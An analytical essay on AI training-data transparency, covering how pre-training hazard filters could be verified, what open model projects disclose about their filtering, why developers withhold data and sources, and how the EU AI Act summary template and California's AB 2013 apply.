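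Developers reuse each other's corpora. For example, EleutherAI, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all drew web pages from DCLM, a public collection. A well-made hazard filter applied to a popular collection would therefore benefit every model trained on it, including models from teams that would never have built a filter.

On balance, the case against publishing is strong for the removed text, fairly strong for a classifier trained on truly dangerous material, and weak for nearly everything else.

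### Between secrecy and full publication

The simplest compromise is to publish statistics about the filter and keep the filter itself private. Readers can then catch some false claims, because the statistics constrain one another. A filter's recall can't exceed the share of documents it removed divided by the share that are hazardous. If 0.1% of a corpus is hazardous and the developer removed 0.05% of it, recall is at most 50%. Likewise, a filter that removed 0.5% of documents can't have wrongly removed much more than 0.5% of the harmless ones. But error rates depend on the test set, so a developer could report 98% recall on scientific papers and leave readers to assume that the figure holds for web pages. The statistics are therefore useful only with a description of the documents they were measured on.

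An auditor can avoid this problem by testing the developer's filter without seeing the corpus. The auditor assembles a secret set of hazardous and harmless documents, and the developer runs its filter on them under supervision. The auditor then publishes the recall and the false positive rate for each kind of document. Neither side reveals anything dangerous to the public, and the developer can't tune the filter to the test. The developer could still show the auditor one filter and use another. To guard against that, it could publish a digital fingerprint of its corpus before training. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the text, but it changes if anyone alters a single document, so an auditor who later inspects the corpus can confirm that it hasn't changed since before training.

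Vetted auditors are probably the best option for weapons-related data, but they can't fully replace publication. An auditor answers only the questions in the contract. Because C4 was public, researchers could examine it without being commissioned, and they found that its word list had removed a lot of writing in African American English. Its makers had apparently not thought to ask about this. The public also has to trust the auditor, who may depend on developers for future work.

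Harmless stand-ins, which EleutherAI and Rathi and Radford used in their research, are another way to avoid the trade-off. A company could use its real pipeline to filter out a harmless technical subject, publish everything from that run, including the discards, and keep the weapons filter private. Outsiders could then confirm that the method works and that the team is competent, but not that the method works equally well on weapons, where examples are rarer and experts disagree more about what counts. The result would be a rough upper limit on how well the weapons filter works, since a pipeline that fails on an easy subject is unlikely to succeed on a difficult one.

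A developer could combine these measures by publishing the full recipe, the amount of data removed and the results of an audit, demonstrating the method openly on a stand-in, and withholding only the weapons classifier and the data it removed. An honest critic would still have nearly everything they need.

### What documented projects disclose about safety filters

Developers who publish their training data tend to filter it less carefully for hazards than developers who keep theirs private.

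Olmo has the most thorough documentation. The pipeline for the first version's corpus already filtered for content, language and quality, according to *OLMo* (2024). For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a list of web addresses to remove spam and adult sites, and applied other filters for privacy and quality. None of the pre-training steps they describe targets text about weapons. If anything, their method of choosing proportions could have increased the amount of such text. They trained many tiny models on different mixes and picked the mix predicted to give the best test results, which greatly increased the share of science and software.

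The Allen Institute's later releases document training in more detail. Olmicro, announced on November 30, 2026, is a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers can start from any checkpoint and try a different training recipe. That would suit experiments on when to start filtering, although models this small could only be tested on stand-in subjects.

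Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025, is a collection of about 8 terabytes of text in the public domain or under open licences. It was built mainly to show that developers can train a decent model without using text under disputed copyright. The documented filters cover language, quality, scanning errors, toxic text and personal information. There is no filter for hazardous biology, although the sources include openly licensed papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. EleutherAI must have known about the problem, because it published *Deep Ignorance* two months later, but Common Pile was meant for general use rather than for a safety experiment.

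Apertus is the most careful of these projects about rights and privacy. *Apertus* lists the removal of opted-out sites, personal information and toxic content, and the team released the code that rebuilds the data. Weapons come up later, in manual tests that Xu and colleagues report from before the release of version 1.5. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as offensive hacking. People who download the models must also accept an acceptable use policy. Testing and terms of use help, but neither removes knowledge from the weights.

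SmolLM's developers publish their datasets and the proportions in which they mixed them. Much of the web text comes from FineWeb-Edu. Its makers started with a larger collection, FineWeb, and removed about 92% of it, keeping only the pages that their classifier rated as useful for teaching. The rating does not measure whether a page is hazardous. This may not matter much yet because the SmolLM models are small, but developers can also train larger models on FineWeb-Edu.

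All four projects document filters for quality, privacy, rights or offensive language, but little or nothing that targets dangerous knowledge. The companies that claim to filter out weapons-related material, such as OpenAI, publish neither the filter nor the data. The open projects document so little of this filtering partly because they come mostly from researchers concerned with science, copyright and access, and because their models have lagged behind the most capable ones. That gap is now too small to be reassuring. Ettinger and colleagues report that their best 32-billion-parameter model comes close to Qwen 3, a leading open-weight model of the same size.

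Openness about data also has a limit that none of these projects can remove alone. argmin's *Open and Shut* points out that Olmo's developers used other companies' models, including Qwen for mathematics, to write or select some of the training text, and those companies do not disclose their own training data. An outsider can read all the text Qwen contributed and search it for hazards, but cannot find out what Qwen was trained on.

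The published corpora were not filtered for hazardous content, but outsiders can at least measure how much of it they contain. Anyone with a hazard filter like EleutherAI's could run it over Olmo 3's data, have experts read a sample of the documents it flags, and estimate how much hazardous biology the model was trained on. They could publish that estimate without identifying the flagged documents.

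## Why data are published less often than weights

For most open-weight models, outsiders could not make even that rough estimate, because the developer publishes the weights and keeps the data. DeepSeek's V4 is typical. The company released it in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it. In the model card, DeepSeek (2026) gives the number of parameters (1.6 trillion in the larger version) and outlines several changes to the architecture. It lists two categories of pre-training data, public information from the internet and datasets licensed from third parties. It does not name any website, dataset or supplier, or give the proportions or total amount of data.

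Moonshot's report on its 2025 model Kimi K2 describes 15.5 trillion tokens of training data in four broad categories, such as code and mathematics, but doesn't identify the sources.

### How large the gap is

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly survey, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, of how much AI companies disclose. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern data. Twelve cover how the developer acquired the data, three cover how it processed them, and five cover properties such as size, languages and whether any outsider has access. The average total score was about 41, and training data were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek 0 on the indicator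 for data acquisition methods, even though the company had described the data for an earlier model as web pages and e-books.

Among companies that publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30.

The average for all companies had been 58 a year earlier, but that comparison exaggerates the decline because the team rewrote many indicators and made several harder to satisfy. The team also had to search for information itself when a company did not submit a report. Mistral, which lost 37 points, took part in 2024 but did not submit a report in 2025, so some of its fall may reflect a lack of cooperation rather than new secrecy.

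*GPAI Training Transparency*, a more recent measure from AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades the training data summaries that EU law now requires. Each summary gets one grade for transparency and another for usefulness to people such as copyright owners. The table combines the grades from early December 2026 with Index totals reported in AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* and DEV Community's *Do know about the AI transparency index?*. Those totals fit the averages that Wan and colleagues give.

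| Developer | EU summary: transparency / usefulness | Index total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B / C+ (Nemotron 3 and 3.5) | not scored |
| Mistral | C / C (Mistral Large 3) | 18, apparently for a closed model |
| Meta | C / D+ (Muse Glimmer) | 31 |
| DeepSeek | D+ / D+ (V4) | 32 |
| OpenAI | missing (gpt-oss) | scored on a closed model |
| Alibaba | not listed | 26 |
| Moonshot | not listed | not scored |
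| Z.ai | not listed | not scored |
| Xiaomi | not listed | not scored |

"Missing" means that the Lab believes the law requires a summary and could not find one. The four developers marked "not listed" are not on any of the Lab's lists, which is weaker evidence because the Lab may not have looked at their models yet.

Nvidia is the exception among the large companies. It earned the best grade in the table, and in August 2025 it released 6.6 trillion tokens of pre-training data along with some of its Nemotron models.

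### Reasons to withhold the text

A developer can say where its training text came from without publishing the corpus. Several of the usual explanations justify withholding the corpus but not keeping its sources secret.

Privacy is one reason developers publish data less often than weights. DeepSeek says it screens its pre-training data for personal information, but that some may remain because there is so much text. It also says a small part of its post-training data may be based on anonymised user input. If it published those data and the anonymisation turned out to be poor, it could not take the copies back. Developers also can't take back copies of illegal material that a filter missed, as LAION found. But neither problem prevents a company from saying which websites it copied. The risk also seems manageable for ordinary web text, since the Olmo 3 team screened its documents for personal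 details and then released them.

Contracts justify withholding part of a corpus. A publisher that sells access to its archive is unlikely to let the buyer post it online for free. Wan and colleagues note that outsiders know little about these contracts or what they cost. Some may forbid the developer to name the supplier, which would explain why developers don't disclose licensed sources. These contracts don't cover pages that a developer crawled without an agreement. Many websites forbid crawling or republication in their terms of use, and a developer who has broken those terms has a motive to hide it but no obligation to keep it secret.

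Hosting costs too little to explain why data are published less often than weights. At about 4 bytes per token, the 5.9 trillion pre-training tokens of Olmo 3 take up roughly 24 terabytes uncompressed. Cloud storage costs about $20 per terabyte per month, or around $500 a month for the full dataset. Network charges could add a thousand dollars or more for each full download. These are small sums for a company that spends millions on a single training run. Preparing the text for publication costs more, because lawyers and privacy specialists have to check whether material used for training is also fit to distribute. Publishing only a list of sources doesn't require this preparation.

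Copyright is the best reason for not publishing a corpus. A developer who publishes one distributes complete copies of every book and article in it, which is legally different from training a model on them. An American court could accept the training as fair use and still treat the publication as infringement. The EU's exception for text and data mining permits the use of works whose owners have not opted out, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). But the exception covers copying for analysis and does not allow a developer to distribute the copies.

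Publishing a corpus can expose the publisher to copyright complaints, as happened with Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. Books3 became part of the Pile, the dataset that EleutherAI released in 2020. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group demanded the removal of Books3, and the site that hosted it took it down, but companies that had already trained on it kept their models.

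### Reasons to keep quiet about sources

Meta's experience with Books3 shows how naming a source can lead to a lawsuit. In February 2023 its paper on the first Llama model listed Books3 among the training data. In July several authors sued and cited the paper as evidence. Later that month Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. The vaguer description would be a natural reaction to the lawsuit, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused it. Meta won the main ruling in 2025, but only after two years in court.

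Anthropic agreed to pay authors much more in 2025: $1.5 billion, in a settlement covering close to 500,000 books, or about $3,000 each. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be fair use, and the remaining dispute was over Anthropic downloading and keeping pirated copies. How a developer obtained a text can therefore matter more in court than whether it trained on it, and a list of sources would reveal how the developer obtained the text.

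Keeping data sources secret lowers the chance of a lawsuit and delays any that comes, but once a case begins, the court can order the company to hand over its records. Anthropic had not announced that it used pirate libraries, and the authors' lawyers learned the details during the case that led to the settlement.

The risk of copyright lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because the developers with the least to fear from American and European courts disclose the least about their training data. Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have most of their assets in China, yet they disclose less than Nvidia, which was sued by authors in 2024 over the Books3 dataset.

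Trade secrecy may account for some of the difference. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) calls training data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Parts of a data recipe take a lot of work to develop. The Olmo 3 team, for example, trained many tiny models to choose the proportions of its mix. A rival with a company's proportions and filters would save that work, and it could not easily recover them from the weights alone. So a developer can reasonably release a model's weights while keeping secret the data recipe it will use for the next one.

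Trade secrecy is a poor reason for hiding details that competitors could not use. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that most developers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but don't say which of its dated releases they used. Any competitor can download every release, so the date has almost no commercial value, but a newspaper could use it to check whether its articles were in the data. The Lab also found that none of the summaries it assessed mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Some of these gaps may be due to carelessness, but the pattern fits fear of lawsuits better than protection of know-how. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, argues that trade secrecy should not be a blanket excuse where the public has a legitimate reason to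 know.

Neither explanation fits DeepSeek well. It already gives competitors its weights and a description of its architecture, and it is harder to sue than an American company. Developers like DeepSeek may also be withholding their data because some of them came from rivals' models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, so a developer who named such a source would be admitting to a breach of contract. If the American accusation about Kimi K3 is true, Moonshot has this reason to say little about its data. It would also have a reason not to publish them, because a reader might recognise another model's style.

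The evidence for this is thin and consists mostly of accusations by competitors and by a government that supports them. This explanation also covers only why developers don't disclose synthetic text, not why they don't disclose web pages. Developers have nothing to hide when the other model's licence allows such use, and Olmo's developers said openly that they had used Qwen.

### Do documented models lose quality?

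Developers could also fear that documented data make a worse model. The best models with documented data trail the strongest models overall, but much of that gap probably comes from differences in computing power.

Olmo 3 offers a fairly good comparison, since its largest model performs nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly six times as many as the Allen Institute used to pre-train Olmo 3. For models of equal size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so the Allen Institute came close with about a sixth of the compute. This suggests that publishing the corpus reduced quality very little, although Olmo 3 was trained partly on text written by Qwen and so benefited indirectly from some of Alibaba's undisclosed data.

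Developers can document their training data without limiting them to text that anyone may republish. Common Pile contains only such text, and 7-billion-parameter models trained on it did about as well as the first two generations of Llama at the same size and with similar compute. The restriction therefore seems workable for small models. But Common Pile's 8 terabytes amount to only about 2 trillion tokens, and a developer who wanted 36 trillion could not find them in such sources. At that scale, requiring companies to publish the whole corpus would probably lower model quality, while requiring them to list its sources would not.

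The documented projects are a weaker guide to legal risk. The Allen Institute republished billions of web pages that it does not own, but a copyright owner gains little by suing a non-profit research institute and might look bad doing it. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could face a very different response if it did the same. Nvidia's example is more relevant to such a company, although Nvidia has an unusual reason to publish training data, since people who train models on the data buy its chips.

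### What weights bring without data

A developer who publishes weights gets most of the commercial benefits of openness at once. People download the model, build products on it and report problems, and the developer gets a reputation for being open. Few of those users need the training data. The people who do are mostly researchers, copyright owners and competitors, who rarely pay the developer anything.

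The possible cost of disclosure is much larger. Suppose a company trained on 100,000 books that it had no right to copy, and would have to pay $3,000 for each if it lost in court. If publishing a list of sources raised the chance of losing by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $3 million. A company with clean data would avoid this cost but might still have to pay lawyers to prove that its data were clean.

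Developers can call a model "open" without publishing its training data. The Open Source Initiative requires detailed information about data, but it has no power over companies that use the term more loosely. DeepSeek's model card, for instance, describes the model's licence as free and open-source. European law also exempts open-source developers from some paperwork if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free licence. They do not have to publish the training data to qualify.

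Customers can give developers a reason to disclose more. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, were much more transparent than those selling to consumers. One likely reason is that a bank building on a model worries about inheriting its legal problems and asks where the data came from before signing a contract. People who download free weights have no contract to negotiate. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is worst, and suggest that governments consider whether to intervene.

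### The European training data summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the purpose is to make training data more transparent and to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright owners, exercise their rights.

The Act excuses open-source developers from some duties, mainly providing technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that this exemption never covers the summary or the duty to have a copyright policy, and that models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, do not qualify for it.

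Developers that release a model on the EU market on or after 2 August 2025 must publish the summary by the time of release, on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. For older models, they have until 2 August 2027, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so its summary was due at release. Moonshot released Kimi K2 a few weeks earlier and can wait until 2027, but Kimi K3 needed a summary from its first day on the European market.

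Developers have to follow the Commission's template, which covers every stage from pre-training to post-training. It has one part on the model and the overall size of the data, one on sources, and one on processing. For size, developers tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band includes Olmo 3's pre-training corpus, and would also include a corpus a thousandth of that size. Kieran Maynard, who compares published summaries on a personal website, reports that Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro are in the top band.

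In the part on sources, developers state whether they used public datasets, licensed data, other private data, their own web crawls, user data or synthetic data. The template requires more detail about crawls than about licensed data. Larger companies must list the top 10% of web domains they crawled, by the amount of text they took. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported disagreement about the scope of this requirement. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomed the categories but criticised the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures.

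### From 5 summaries to 80

When Blankvoort and colleagues reviewed the published summaries in early 2026, they found only five to assess. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, although the duty had applied for months. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reports that all the models with summaries were small, open-source or both. Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that the large companies were taking advantage of the period before the Commission could enforce the rule. They rejected the idea that the work was too hard, since small teams had managed it.

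The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A package of amendments in July delayed other parts of the Act, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the training summary among the duties that already apply.

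Several large companies published summaries shortly before the deadline. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated 29 July, four days before fines became possible. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 more models should have one. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer that had published one.

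On 29 August the Commission sent binding requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not taken part in informal talks. It did not name the companies, but Arab 48 reports that some were Chinese. By early December the Lab had found 80 summaries, including ones from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

Companies had also released many more models, and the Lab's count of missing summaries had risen from 20 to 46. The share of models with a summary was 66% in August and 63% in December. Both percentages are rough, because the Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary and leaves out several important Chinese developers. Enforcement seems to have led companies that had published nothing to start publishing summaries, but not for every model. OpenAI, for example, had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

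The quality of the largest companies' summaries has hardly improved. Of the 64 summaries that the Lab had graded by December, 13 scored B+ or better for transparency. These came from public projects, open-source groups and smaller companies, including Apertus, Hugging Face and the French company Pleias. Nvidia got a B for its main Nemotron family. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft scored above C+.

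Many of the low grades are due to vague wording. In August no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain step to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. Maynard notes that Google's summary answers only three of the six questions about types of source. Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice has not guaranteed a good summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes three large developers that signed the code but then released models without meeting the template's standard. xAI published a summary without signing the chapters on transparency and copyright.

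No company seems to have been fined for a missing or poor summary as of December 2026. A fine would probably worry a company with large European sales more than a Beijing company that gives its weights away. The power to restrict a model's availability also does little about weights that people have already downloaded.

### Proposals that would make silence expensive

The Commission is considering changes to copyright law that would alter the incentives more directly. Slaughter and May's account of the Commission's autumn consultation lists possible duties to identify crawlers, keep records and submit to independent audits, as well as a rebuttable presumption that a developer used a protected work, linked to the existing transparency duties. Under such a presumption, the developer would need good records to prove that a work was not in its secret corpus, instead of the publisher having to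 prove that it was. Withholding information about training data would then increase the developer's risk of losing a lawsuit instead of reducing it.

Thirteen member states led by Germany want creators to have a legal right to payment when companies use their work in training, according to Refresher's *Zarábajú miliardy na cudzej práci*. If the payment were a flat levy, developers would have much less reason to hide their sources, because they would owe the same amount whatever they disclosed. With a payment for each work used, however, every source they disclosed would increase what they owed.

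Neither proposal is law, and the Commission has said that the options in its consultation do not indicate its preference. The EU's highest court has also not yet settled how existing copyright law applies. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) reports that the court's first case on generative AI got only as far as an adviser's opinion on 3 November.

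### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems, free or paid, that have been released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and are available to people in California. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether they bought or licensed any of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data.

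The law has no exemption for open-source developers, and it reaches further back than the European rule, which gives older models until 2027. But it provides no template, so companies can decide how much detail "high-level" requires. It also sets no penalty, and enforcement would probably have to rely on the state's general ban on unfair business practices. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it forces companies to give up trade secrets.

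### Whether the rules cover safety filters

Neither law requires developers to publish what an outsider would need to judge a safety filter.

The European template's part on processing requires developers to describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content. That covers child sexual abuse material and perhaps some terrorist manuals, but not most of what a weapons filter targets, because a journal article about a dangerous virus is legal. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* explains that developers need not reveal trade secrets in this part and that a further section, for any other processing, is optional. A developer could describe its weapons filter there or leave the section blank.

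The Act's technical documentation goes further because it must describe how the developer curated its data, including any filtering. Developers give it to regulators on request, but the public does not see it. Open-source developers do not have to prepare it unless their model poses systemic risk. The Commission could therefore learn how a developer filtered the data for a very capable open-weight model, but not for a smaller one.

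Of the two laws, only California's could make a developer mention a safety filter in public. Developers must state in the summary whether they cleaned, processed or modified the datasets, and for what purpose. A developer who removed text about weapons should presumably disclose that, but one sentence would be enough, and OpenAI has already published more than that about gpt-oss.

The Transparency Index sets a higher standard for disclosure than either law. Its three indicators on processing credit companies for describing each method, its purpose and how they carried it out, but none requires an error rate. Moonshot could satisfy both laws and earn all three points without disclosing how much security material it removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, or how much its filter missed.
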